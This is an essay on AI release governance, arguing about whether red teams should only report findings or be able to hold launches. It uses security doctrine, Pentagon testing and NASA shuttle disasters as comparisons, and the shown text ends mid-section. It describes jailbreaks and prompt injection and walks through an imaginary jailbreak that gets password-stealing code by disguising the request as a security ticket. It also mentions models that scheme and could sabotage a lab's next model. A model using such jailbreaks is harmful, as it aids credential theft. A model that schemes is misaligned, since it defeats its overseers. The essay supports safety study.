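# Should an AI Lab's Red Team Decide Whether a Model Is Released?

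## From a red-team finding to a release decision

An AI red team attacks an AI model to find how it can fail or how someone could misuse it. Some red-teamers work for the company that built the model and some do not. The companies that build the most capable models, usually called labs, have red teams test them before launch. Someone then makes the release decision, which covers whether to make the model available, to whom, and with which safeguards. People disagree about whether the red team should have a say in that decision, and how much.

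The term "red team" comes from the military and computer security, where a red team plays the enemy to expose weak points in a plan or a network. Microsoft set up a red team for AI in 2018. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin et al.) dates the wider practice to 2022, when OpenAI had experts attack its image generator DALL·E 2 and Anthropic paid crowdworkers to write prompts to elicit harmful answers from a language model. A US executive order of October 2023 supplied a broad official definition, "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Researchers still disagree on what the work should include and how to score it, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports a concern that some of it is for show.

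### What red teams do and who is on them

Most AI red-teaming consists of talking to the model. Testers look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it was trained to refuse. They also look for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page or email that the model reads while doing a task for someone else.

For a large launch, a lab uses several groups of testers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model launched in September 2026, lists the company's own red teamers, who could read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies while they attacked. It also lists automated attackers (models that OpenAI trained to break other models), four private red-teaming firms, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and two security companies, Irregular and Gray Swan. The four firms could see which safeguard layer had blocked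 them, which ordinary customers cannot. Government AI safety institutes also run evaluations, as *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) notes. For an earlier model, GPT-4o, OpenAI brought in more than 100 outsiders from 29 countries, according to its entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

Some of these people are new to the work. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 practitioners in China, including employees, outsourced testers and university researchers, and more than half had under a year's experience. Testers who work outside the lab are also not necessarily independent. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) raises this doubt about the outside evaluators whom Anthropic and OpenAI increasingly use.

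Routine benchmark testing, unlike red teaming, gives every model the same fixed set of questions and scoring rule, so the scores can be compared. Red teamers adapt their approach to what the model does and look for failures that nobody has listed; one security practitioner told Singh and colleagues that red teams are for "the stuff you haven't considered". Once testers know of an attack, the lab can add it to a fixed set and run it against every later model. OpenAI keeps sets of attacks that worked on its older models. On the cybersecurity set, Astra refused 91.5% of the attacks (95% interval 88.4% to 94.4%), compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

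### One finding, step by step

In an imaginary case, a lab is four weeks from launching a model. The model refuses to write password-stealing software when asked outright, but a red teamer discovers that it sometimes complies if the request looks like a work ticket from a company's security department. To measure how often this happens, the red teamer writes 20 such requests and submits each one 20 times, because models' answers are partly random and a prompt that fails once may work the next time. Of the 400 attempts, 12 succeed. A finding is the documented result, including the method, the severity and how often the attack succeeded.

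In one round of testing, 12 of 400 attempts (3%) worked. The lab wants to know the rate across all the attempts that users might make, and the 400 are only a sample of those. The 95% interval, which is roughly the range of true rates that would fit the tester's result, runs from about 1.7% to 5.2%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls claims about the tested attempts descriptive and claims about the wider rate inferential. It separates both from evaluative claims, such as "this model is unsafe", which need some view of what safety is.

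An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. When p is 3%, that chance is 26% for 10 attempts, 78% for 50 and 95% for 100. An earlier study found a 31% success rate for 160 supposedly harmful prompts on an older open model, Llama 2 7B Chat, with a single try and no attack technique. When Chouldechova and colleagues drew 50 answers to each prompt at a high randomness setting, the rate rose to 83%. A success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts. OpenAI gives that number for Gray Swan's prompt-injection tests, in which attacks succeeded within 15 attempts per scenario 8.5% of the time on Astra and 27.0% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

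The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. But all 12 successes could have come from one of the 20 requests. That request would then work 60% of the time, and the other 19 might never work, even if the attacker tried them a hundred more times. The finding should give the success rate for each request, because the overall rate is 3% in both cases.

A person or a program also has to judge which attempts succeeded. If the judge catches a share T of the truly harmful answers and wrongly flags a share F of the harmless ones, a true rate α gives a measured rate of Tα + F(1 − α). A grading program with T at 90% and F at 2% would give a measured rate of 3% when the true rate was only 1.1%. When successes are rare, false alarms can make up most of the count. Only 12 answers were counted as successes here, so a person can read them all.

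So far these are questions of fact, except that someone had to define "success". Singh and colleagues conclude that deciding what counts as a failure takes normative judgment. One practitioner described model failures to them as cases where a human would say "this shouldn't have happened". That judgment can be wrong. When Chouldechova and colleagues reread ten prompts that another study had classified as forbidden political uses, they thought answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline and two were fine.

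Next the team grades severity. For Astra, OpenAI first looked at how much forbidden help a jailbreak unlocked and then at whether the model stayed competent under it, since a less competent model writes worse exploits. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026), a guide from the contractor Scale AI, recommends scoring the request and the answer separately and having security experts judge what the model built. In the imaginary case, experts run the 12 programs on an isolated machine and nine of them steal passwords. That result is a fact, but whether a tool that criminals can already buy elsewhere deserves a "high" or a "medium" is partly a judgement about which harms matter most. The lab made much of that judgement earlier, when it wrote the grading scale.

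The lab then adds safeguards: further training on disguised requests, and a filter that checks answers before the user sees them. Tests can show whether these safeguards work, but not how strict they should be. SecureBio found that Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9% of the biology requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and answered 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. Someone decided that stopping more misuse was worth refusing more harmless requests, and that may well have been the right choice.

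The red teamer reruns the same 400 attempts and one succeeds, a rate of 0.25%. The interval, about 0.04% to 1.4%, is entirely below the old one, so the fix works against this attack. A different disguise might still get through. OpenAI therefore tested Astra's safeguards by replaying known jailbreaks, trying systematic variations on them, and searching for new techniques. The replays showed no material backsliding, and the variations produced no working exploits on its benchmark. The search found new jailbreaks, which OpenAI then worked to block.

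Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. The imaginary lab's investigators might roughly estimate that 50 people will try the attack seriously in the first year and that account monitoring will lock each one out after about 20 attempts. At the original 3%, about 23 of the 50 would get at least one harmful answer. At 0.25%, two or three would, and the ends of the interval give a range from fewer than one to about twelve. These are all factual estimates, but nobody can look up the 50 or the 20, and the staff who track abuse of the lab's existing products probably have a better idea of both than the red team. The estimate also leaves out attacks that no one has found yet. OpenAI thinks some jailbreaks that work across many forbidden requests probably exist for any model of this type, so a lab that waited for zero residual risk would never launch.

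The last step is to decide whether to release the model. If it is to be released, a named person should formally decide to proceed despite the residual risk, which is called risk acceptance. That person has to weigh two or three more people with a password stealer, perhaps twelve, against whatever good the model does for everyone else. The red team has not measured that good. Oathout and colleagues point out that most people who ask a model for security help are defenders, and a finding about attackers doesn't show what those defenders would lose from a delay. The labs' published policies don't settle the weighing either. In the excerpts that the evaluation group METR collected in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), Anthropic commits to bringing risk down to "acceptable levels" and OpenAI to having it "sufficiently minimized", but someone still has to decide what is acceptable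 or sufficient.

The dispute over red teams depends on this distinction between establishing facts and weighing them. The definition of success and the severity scale, which testers apply every day, already contain judgements about harm, so the work does not divide quite cleanly between testers who establish the facts and executives who answer for the trade-off. Still, deciding how much risk a useful product justifies is a different kind of task from finding its failures, and skill at breaking models does not obviously make anyone good at it.

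### Kinds of release and how far a lab can undo them

A "go" can mean several things, and the same residual risk is easier to accept when the lab can reverse course.

The lab's own staff use the model first, often to write code. The lab can switch it off at once, but what the model has already done to other systems may be harder to reverse. OpenAI tightened its controls after what it calls the Hugging Face incident, which grew out of tests on hard hacking problems. It now runs alignment tests that can block a model even from internal use. But in *We can't trust them completely* (Gioino, 2026), the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning warn that labs often run models internally without safeguards in place.

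In a limited release, the lab gives access to customers it has vetted. It can close their accounts, but it cannot take back an exploit that one of them has already built. Limited releases also often have looser safeguards. Astra completes 92% of requests for proof-of-concept exploits under OpenAI's programme for vetted security workers, compared with 2.4% under the standard settings. A release decision therefore has to specify the safeguard settings as well as the date.

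General release opens the model to anyone with an account. The lab still runs the model on its own computers, so it can tighten a filter for every user at once or withdraw the model. Withdrawal hurts customers who have built products on the model, so it becomes less likely the longer the model has been out. But if the imaginary lab was wrong about the 50 attackers, it may discover the mistake from its logs and can then respond.

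Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, is the only kind of release a lab cannot undo. Anyone who downloads them can run a copy, retrain it and remove its safeguards. The lab can no longer monitor accounts, so the limit of 20 attempts no longer applies. Even if the repaired model kept its 0.25% rate, an attacker who tried 1,000 times would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Models with published weights also tend to refuse less to begin with. Oathout and colleagues gave models 1,849 prompts that tried to misuse them for hacking. The leading model with published weights gave a forbidden answer to 44% of them, whereas no closed model from a top lab reached 16%.

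### Five powers a tester may have

Suppose the head of product wants a general release on the planned date, but the red team, which succeeded once in 400 attempts, wants another month. The outcome depends on which power the red team has.

- Report: the testers deliver the finding. The head of product may launch anyway and owes them no reply.
- Recommend: the testers also say what they would do, and whoever decides has to consider it. A group of senior staff has this role at OpenAI, where, under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, it recommends safeguards and the leadership approves or rejects them.
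- Hold: the testers can stop the release until the lab fixes the finding or a named superior overrules them in writing.
- Veto: the testers can stop the release and no one inside the organisation can overrule them.
- Decide: the testers are the release authority, meaning that the model needs their yes to ship.

A hold and a veto both stop a launch, but a superior can override a hold by signing to accept the risk, which leaves a record of who accepted it. Testers with a veto only decide whether to object to a launch that someone else proposes. If they have the power to decide on release, they must also approve launches, and so take responsibility for weighing the model's benefits and the drawbacks of delay, which their attacks do not measure.

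The four main answers to the question of who should decide distribute these powers as follows.

| Answer | Power of the lab's red team | Who says go or no-go | Who can launch despite an open finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers only report | Report, sometimes recommend | The lab's executives | The same executives |
| Testers can hold a release | Hold | The lab's executives, once the hold ends | A named superior, in writing |
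| One head runs both functions | Whatever the shared head allows | The shared head | The shared head |
| An outside body decides | Report, with findings going to the outside body | The outside body | No one inside the lab |

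## The case for testers who report and do not decide

The simplest answer is that the red team should only report its findings, and a named executive should decide whether to launch and accept the residual risk. The US government approves its computer systems in roughly this way, and computer security has a long tradition of splitting sensitive jobs between people. The argument for this position has four premises, which don't all support the same conclusion.

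### Why keep testers out of the decision

People who have to answer for a launch have a reason to want mild findings, and they can get them without lying. Suppose that in the imaginary lab all 12 of the original successes came from one of the 20 requests. A tester who was also responsible for the launch date might decide that this request was too contrived for a real criminal to think of, leave it out, and report 0 successes in 380 attempts. Another tester might report only that request's 60% success rate. Either tester could defend the choice. Testers may choose more honestly if their careers don't depend on the launch.

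The power to block a launch may also push testers the other way, toward overstating risk. People will question a tester who approved a model that later helps a thief, but if the tester holds back a harmless model for a month, hardly anyone will find out what they missed. Suppose a serious failure would do 50 units of harm to everyone affected, counted together, and a month's delay would prevent it but do 5 units of harm. The delay is worth it whenever the chance of failure is above 5 in 50, or 10%. A tester who would take the blame for the whole failure but feels only a tenth of the harm from delay would want to hold the model whenever the chance is above 1%, and so has a motive to make a 2% risk sound like 20%.

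The same calculation also counts against letting executives decide. If a head of product feels the full loss from a delay but only a fifth of the harm from a release, because most of that harm falls on strangers, they would launch at any risk below 50%. The worry about blame therefore supports giving the decision to someone who feels both losses in full, and an executive isn't necessarily that person. Testers may also keep exaggerating after they lose the power to block a release, because a red team that can only write reports may learn that executives ignore the mild ones.

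Red-teamers also don't measure what customers would lose from a delay, which is a good reason not to let them decide alone. It is a weaker reason to deny them the power to put a release on hold, since a superior with a wider view can overrule the hold.

The remaining premise is that one named person should own the risk. When a launch needs two approvals, each signer can shift responsibility to the other. The executive can say that the red team cleared the model, and the red team can say that it cleared only the attacks it tried. If the testers only report, an executive who read that the attack worked once in 400 attempts and signed anyway can't say that they approved the launch. But a hold also leaves one person responsible, because the superior who ends it has to sign.

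Together, the premises make a strong case against letting a red team decide whether a model is released. Only the worry about exaggerated findings counts much against letting the team put a release on hold, and that premise has the least evidence.

### Two keys and four clerks

Defenders of the position can also appeal to separation of duties, the rule that no one person should control every step of an action open to error or abuse. Bookkeepers used the rule long before computers existed. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder applied a version of it to computer security in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, calling it "separation of privilege". They argued that a lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one because different people can keep the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes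 and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people both give the correct command.

The example is awkward for anyone who wants testers only to report, because either key-holder can keep the box shut by refusing to turn their key. If the red team had one key to a launch and an executive had the other, the red team could veto the launch, which a team that only reports cannot do.

Saltzer and Schroeder did discuss something closer to a report-only tester. They called it "compromise recording", which means making sure that a break-in leaves a trace even if nothing prevents it. Their example was a flimsy filing cabinet with an unbreakable padlock. A thief can get at the papers only by damaging the cabinet, so the owner will know. A written finding that an executive ignored is a similar trace, and it helps afterwards provided that someone keeps it and the right people see it. Saltzer and Schroeder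 thought the idea fitted computers badly, because a clever attacker can undo the damage and alter the records. They also presented all their principles as warnings, not absolute rules.

In 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, applied the bookkeepers' separation of duties to computer security. They pointed out that military security was mostly about keeping secrets, whereas a business worries more about fraud and mistakes in its records. In the Clark-Wilson model, staff can change important data only through procedures that someone has checked and certified, and the firm divides the procedures among different people. For a purchase, for instance, one person authorises the order, another records that the goods have arrived, a third records the invoice and a fourth authorises payment, which should go out only if the earlier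 steps are in order.

Clark and Wilson's most basic rule was that anyone who can create or certify a procedure must not be able to run it on live data. Although this keeps a checker from carrying out the action, a checker can still have a good deal of power without deciding anything. In the purchase example, the warehouse clerk doesn't choose what the firm buys, but if the goods never arrive, the clerk records no delivery and the firm doesn't pay.

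That October, the National Bureau of Standards (now the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST) co-sponsored a workshop in response to the paper, as NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems* records. Nash and Poland challenged the paper's details by describing a commercial product, already widely used to protect financial transactions, that separated duties sensibly but failed Clark and Wilson's rules. So there has never been a single correct way to divide the work.

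NIST's catalogue of security measures for federal computer systems, SP 800-53, includes an entry on separation of duties, AC-5, which STIG Viewer's *Separation of Duties* reproduces. The entry tells organisations to identify the duties they need to separate and to set people's access accordingly. One of NIST's examples is that the staff who control access to a system shouldn't also run its audits. The stated aim is to reduce the risk of "malevolent activity without collusion", so that anyone who wanted to cheat would need an accomplice. The problem at an AI lab is somewhat different, because the testers and the executive may all be honest but under pressure from the same launch date. Splitting the job between two people does less good if the same pressure affects both.

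AC-5 doesn't settle whether a tester may stop a launch. For that, other entries in the catalogue are more useful.

### The assessor and the official who signs

Before a federal agency switches on a computer system, it is supposed to follow a process much like the report-only position, described across several entries in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. The agency chooses an assessor, and a senior official, the "authorizing official", must approve a plan of what to test and how before testing starts. The assessor checks whether the safeguards work and writes a report, and the agency plans how to fix the weaknesses. The authorizing official then decides whether the system may operate and, if so, explicitly accepts the risk.

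The best support for the report-only position comes from an addition to the assessment rules, CA-2(1), which calls for independent assessors with no conflict of interest over the system's development or operation. They may not assess their own work, act as advocates for the organisation that hired them, or "act as management". Deciding whether a system goes live is surely a management job, so an assessor who made that decision would no longer be independent in NIST's sense. On this point the doctrine separates the tester from the decider, for much the same reason that supporters of the report-only position give.

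The authorizing official also fits the other premises fairly well. NIST expects that person to oversee the system's budget or be responsible for the work that depends on the system, so the official should know what harm a delay would do. The official is also personally accountable for the risk.

A lab that copied this arrangement would have to watch for two problems. First, the federal official approves the test plan and decides how independent the assessor needs to be. An executive with those powers over a red team could leave an awkward attack out of the plan and never have to overrule a finding about it. Second, the federal official accepts risk to "individuals, other organizations, and the Nation", and NIST requires the official to be a federal employee because authorisation is a federal responsibility. A lab executive who signs for a password-stealing risk also accepts it on behalf of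 strangers, but has no comparable public duty to them.

The process has also gone wrong in practice. ProPublica investigated how the government approved GCC High, a Microsoft cloud service for sensitive data. A federal programme called FedRAMP reviews such services so that each agency doesn't have to start from scratch. Microsoft hired outside firms to assess the service, as the rules required. According to a former FedRAMP reviewer, two of them, Coalfire and Kratos, told FedRAMP privately that they couldn't get the information they needed for a proper assessment. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to raise concerns privately because it knew they might not want to criticise a paying client in an official report. Kratos says it stands by its official assessment.

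Neither firm had any say over the authorisation, so the report-only position implies that they had no reason to soften their findings. If the reviewer's account is right, they softened them anyway because the company they were assessing paid them. Experiments on auditors also suggest that this kind of payment softens findings. Taking the launch decision away from testers removes one source of pressure, but not the pressure of being paid by the company they assess.

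FedRAMP's own reviewers could refuse an application, but they didn't behave as someone worried about exaggeration would expect. In 2020 they asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where the service encrypted data. Over the next five years or so they received what they considered partial answers, and they neither rejected the application nor approved it. Agencies could use the service in the meantime, and many did. By late 2024 the reviewers still lacked confidence in its security, but they authorised it with a warning to buyers. They felt they had little choice, largely because so much of Washington already depended on it. Microsoft says it provided "comprehensive documentation" and fixed problems where possible.

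This is one case, and much of the account comes from former officials who were unhappy with the outcome. Still, it suggests that people with the power to block may be more likely to give in than to raise false alarms, at least when customers are impatient. The product was also in use during the review, which matters because by 2024 a refusal would have disrupted the Justice Department, whereas in 2020 it would have annoyed Microsoft.

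### Inspectors who test and also stop

In other fields, the people who inspect something can also stop it from going ahead. A building inspector who finds dangerous wiring can order work to stop, or refuse the certificate that lets people move in. A US meat inspector can withhold the federal mark a plant needs to sell its meat. Both inspectors are separate from the people whose work they check, and people don't generally think they violate separation of duties by acting on what they find.

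So the doctrine firmly supports separating the builder from the tester, but gives much weaker support to separating the tester from the power to stop a release. NIST's ban on acting as management rules out an assessor who approves systems. But a building inspector doesn't approve a building in that sense, because the owner decided to build it and the inspector can only say that it isn't ready.

Defenders of the report-only position can fairly reply that building inspectors apply a code somebody else wrote. Inspectors check whether the wire is thick enough for the current, and they don't have to consider whether the town needs the house. A red team has no such code for most of what it finds. If it also decided on release, it would often have to make up the rules it was applying, which would be worrying in a building inspector too.

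A lab could set a rule in advance, for example that no model goes on general release if a disguised request for password-stealing software works more than once in 1,000 attempts. The red team would then only be applying the lab's own rule when it stopped a launch. But the 0.1% limit lies inside the interval for the repaired model in the imaginary case, so that model might pass or fail. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below the limit, the testers would need about 3,000 attempts without a success, assuming the attempts are independent. If the rule doesn't say how many attempts are enough, somebody has to decide that four weeks before the launch, which reopens the question of who decides.

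The inspector is therefore a fair model for failures that a lab can define ahead of time, and the case for restricting testers to reports is weak for those failures. The case is stronger for new kinds of failure, which red teams mainly exist to find, because a lab can't set a limit in advance for an attack that nobody has thought of.

### The Pentagon's test office

The US Department of Defense has had a report-only tester since 1983, when Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) after scandals over poorly tested weapons. A letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cites the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, as one example. The office oversees operational tests, which are meant to establish whether a weapon is useful in combat as well as whether it meets its technical specifications.

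The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation (DOT&E) approves test plans, reviews the results and reports to Congress, according to Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Restructures Testing Office and Oversight List, Prompting Questions Over XM7 Testing*. The watchdog group POGO notes that the law requires a test of combat readiness before a weapon goes into mass production. However, the director can't stop the programme if the test goes badly. The introduction to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) describes the director as the secretary's "senior advisor", and the secretary can reject the advice.

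This puts the director in a stronger position than a lab's red team would have if it reported only to the head of product. Congress also reads the director's reports, and it controls the money. The secretary may let a programme continue despite a damning report, but the programme could still have trouble getting funded. The director also has the power to approve test plans, which NIST gives to the official who makes the decision, so a military service can't simply leave out the conditions under which its new weapon fails.

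In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent test office cut from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader (The Washington Times, 2025). In his memo, Hegseth called some of the office's functions redundant and said they hindered the rapid delivery of weapons. The promised saving was $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025).

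A year later, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, looked at the results. The totals below come from figures in its report *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

| | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts | 89 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025), then 45 (January 2026) |
| Weapon programmes under oversight | 265 (fiscal 2024) | 173 (fiscal 2025) |

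The letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, also citing GAO, puts the number of posts before the cuts at 126, so the size of the drop depends on what is counted. GAO gave several reasons for the shorter list of programmes and accepted that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. But it found that the remaining staff each had more programmes, including some in types of warfare they didn't know well. The order ended the office's contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that managed the test data, and staff couldn't access the data for about two months. The office also lost senior civilians whose rank had put it "on more equal standing" with the military leaders in charge of weapons.

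GAO concluded that troops were now more likely to receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls". The finding concerns the office's capacity and doesn't establish that any particular flawed weapon has reached troops. If one has, the office might no longer have the staff to notice.

Some programmes avoid the office's oversight altogether. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) describes a fast track that lets programmes skip the usual steps in buying weapons. As of February 2026, the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 efforts on the fast track, and GAO heard concerns that the military services might be using it to avoid operational tests. An AI lab could similarly avoid testing by calling a new model an update to an old one.

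By the end of July 2026, the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website. The department called this a security measure, but POGO found in mid-August that anyone with the direct links could still open the reports.

Hegseth did all this without overruling a single finding. He set the staffing of the testers who advise him, and testers who can only report are especially vulnerable to that kind of control. When a programme drops off the oversight list, the office writes no report on it and the programme carries on. If programmes had needed the office's consent to proceed, cutting its staff would have delayed them, and the military services would have wanted the staff back. But a secretary who wanted weapons faster might then have tried to remove the power of consent as well, so having that power wouldn't have made the office safe.

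Congress provides what protection the office has. In the defence act for fiscal 2026, it told the secretary to request enough money for the director to do the job. Warren and fellow lawmakers say the department hasn't complied. They can at least demand an explanation, but no one can do so on behalf of a red team whose reports never leave the lab.

### An evaluation team and a separate board

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the evaluation group Apollo Research, applies the split between testing and deciding to AI labs. It is about internal deployment, where a lab's own staff use a model that may never go on sale. Its main concern is a model that schemes, meaning it covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. If the lab used such a model for research, it could plant flaws in the lab's next model.

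Under one proposal, an Internal Deployment Team of technical and governance staff would evaluate a model before anyone in the lab could use it. If the model produced a result that the lab had set in advance as a tripwire, the team would restrict who could use it and how. The team would then write a technical report for an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, which would decide whether to allow internal use, after consulting outside experts if it was unsure. If the board approved, it would also write the policy on which staff could use the model and for what. It could later audit that use and ask for more tests.

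Stix and colleagues would prefer a board of independent experts from outside the company, because employees have more conflicts of interest. They suggest that government officials could sit on the board instead if models become a matter of national security.

This proposal separates testers from deciders more thoroughly than NIST or OpenAI does, because it also takes the decision away from the people who want to use the model. But the team that evaluates the model does more than report, since it also puts the restrictions in place. If it then tells the board that the restrictions are effective, it is assessing its own work, which NIST forbids. The lab could avoid this by having a different red team attack the restrictions.

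A board of outside experts is a less obvious improvement. Its members could be blamed for a harmful release but would lose little from a delay, so they might be as cautious as a tester with a veto. If they wanted the company to reappoint them, they might instead favor release. They would also decide as a group, so no one named person would be responsible for the risk. A lab could ask the chair to sign for the board, but the chair wouldn't run the lab and couldn't do much about the risk after signing.

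The board would also need protection from the company that appointed it. Stix and colleagues concede in a footnote that an outside board is not a sure solution if others can disband or overrule it, and they cite what happened to OpenAI's previous board.

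## The case for letting testers hold a release

The case for a hold starts with the risk that a lab will ignore advice near a deadline. In the imaginary lab, the head of product has told customers the launch date, and the red team's report arrives a week before it. If the report is only advice, the easiest response is to ignore it and launch, which a hold would prevent.

### Stopping a launch and approving one

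Testers with a hold have much less power than testers who decide on releases. They can cross launches off the executive's list but can't add any. If the red team became careless, or too friendly with the company, it would stop nothing, and the lab would be roughly where it was with no red team. A careless team with the power to decide could launch a dangerous model itself. (This is slightly too kind to holds, because an executive who knows that the red team can stop a launch may check less carefully.)

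Testers also need to know less to hold a release than to approve one. One serious flaw justifies delaying a launch while people investigate it, and nobody has to weigh the model's benefits first.

Without limits, a power to stop a release becomes, in effect, a power to approve it. Testers who could object on any ground, for as long as they liked, could block every launch until the product suited them. A hold therefore needs a list of permitted grounds and a time limit.

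A hold also delays the launch when the evidence is inconclusive, whereas the model launches by default if testers can only advise. For example, the repaired model's one success in 400 attempts can't show whether it meets a limit of 0.1%.

### The night before Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in a booster rocket, past rubber seals called O-rings. According to testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, an objection from the boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, nearly stopped the launch. People often cite the launch instead as a case of managers overruling engineers who could only advise.

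The evening before, Thiokol's engineers spoke by telephone with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F. On the coldest previous flight, the O-rings had been at 53°F, and soot had leaked past them. The engineers recommended not launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior official at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch over Thiokol's objection.

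Thiokol's managers asked to leave the call for five minutes and were gone for about thirty. During the break, one of them told the vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Two engineers kept arguing against the launch, and one of them, Roger Boisjoly, testified that no engineer spoke in favour. Four managers then decided to recommend launching, and one of them signed a fax with the recommendation. The commission concluded that the managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer.

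Thiokol's objection had worked much like a hold, but it was the company's objection, so managers could withdraw it without the engineers' agreement. NASA's top launch officials never heard about the argument. The launch director later testified that he wouldn't have launched if he had known about the 53°F limit. His testimony should be discounted a little because he gave it after seven people had died, but the commission also thought a clear statement of the engineers' doubts would probably have prevented the launch that day.

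The burden of proof had also shifted during the call. Lund was used to convincing Marshall that the boosters were ready, but that night, he testified, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". The engineers couldn't prove it, because a flight at 75°F had also leaked soot, which left the link with cold open to argument, and Boisjoly admitted that he couldn't quantify the danger. A red-teamer with one success in 400 attempts would have similar trouble proving that a model wasn't ready.

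Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, fairly complained that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that under this rule the shuttle might not fly until April. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, objected to the launch on better grounds. He doubted that anyone had qualified the whole booster even down to 40°F, so he couldn't see how NASA could accept a launch below that. To make this objection, he had to show only that nobody had proved the seal would work in such cold, not that it would fail. NASA officials told him that this was not his concern and that they would pass on his comments "in advisory capacity".

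Mulloy had even placed a formal hold, which NASA called a "launch constraint," on the boosters after a seal was damaged in 1985, but he then waived it for six flights in a row. The officials above him knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers. If a project's own manager can lift a hold without telling anyone, it is barely stronger than advice.

### What NASA built after Columbia

After the Challenger disaster, the commission that investigated it recommended a safety office with direct authority across NASA. NASA created the office but didn't give it that authority, and most safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for money. In 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way home, killing another seven astronauts, because foam from its fuel tank had damaged a wing during launch.

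The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes safety staff who had stayed largely silent, although NASA officials told the investigators that any employee could stop an operation at the first hint of a problem. One programme controlled the schedule, the budget, the technical requirements and the exemptions from them. Of the 4,222 hazards in the most critical category, 3,233 had waivers, and more than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board, as Warwick reported for FlightGlobal.

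The board recommended an independent engineering authority that would own the technical requirements and be the only body able to waive them. It would also independently verify launch readiness, be funded directly by headquarters and have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Such an authority can stop a launch whenever the shuttle fails a requirement, so the grounds for a hold are written down. An earlier task force had suggested giving a safety office one of three keys needed for every launch. The board called that imperfect, but agreed that an independent safety function should be able to stop launch preparations.

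As evidence, the board cited organisations that already worked this way. The Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit, verifies rockets for the US Air Force, following each one from design to countdown. The rockets it checked failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial launches. Differences between the rockets and years of checking may each explain part of that gap, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the power to stop a launch.

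NASA first gave the new authority to individual "warrant holders". *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) explains that NASA later replaced them with separate engineering and safety chains that run alongside project management up to the head of the agency. Under NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, a waiver needs the agreement of whoever agreed to the original requirement, and the next level up must be told about it. The second rule would have alerted Mulloy's superiors to his six waivers.

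NASA's new arrangements were tested in June 2006, when about 20 senior officials voted on whether the shuttle Discovery was ready to fly. Kestenbaum (2006) reported two votes against, from the chief engineer, Chris Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor. Both feared that foam around brackets on the fuel tank would break off and wreck the shuttle. On its own risk scale, NASA had rated such a loss "probable" over the life of the programme. Michael Griffin, who ran the agency, decided to launch because he thought this rating too high and wanted to finish the space station before the shuttles retired in 2010.

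Harwood (2006) reports in *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew* that both men crossed out "I concur" on the flight certificate and wrote by hand that they were "no go". They added that they wouldn't appeal, because the crew of a damaged shuttle could wait in the space station for rescue. Griffin then explained his reasoning to reporters at length, as *NASA Chief Michael Griffin's STS-121 Flight Rationale Explained* records.

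Discovery returned safely, but that doesn't prove Griffin right, since even a flight with a serious risk usually lands safely. The certificate is still a good example for a lab to follow, because it shows who objected and why they were willing to let the launch go ahead. The two officials accepted the decision because there was a fallback for the crew. For an AI model, the fallback might be a limited release to vetted customers.

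### One hundred releases

Suppose a lab considers 100 releases over some years, and 10 of them are dangerous. Its testers flag 80% of the dangerous ones and, by mistake, 10% of the safe ones. If the testers could hold every release they flagged, they would hold 8 dangerous releases and 9 safe ones.

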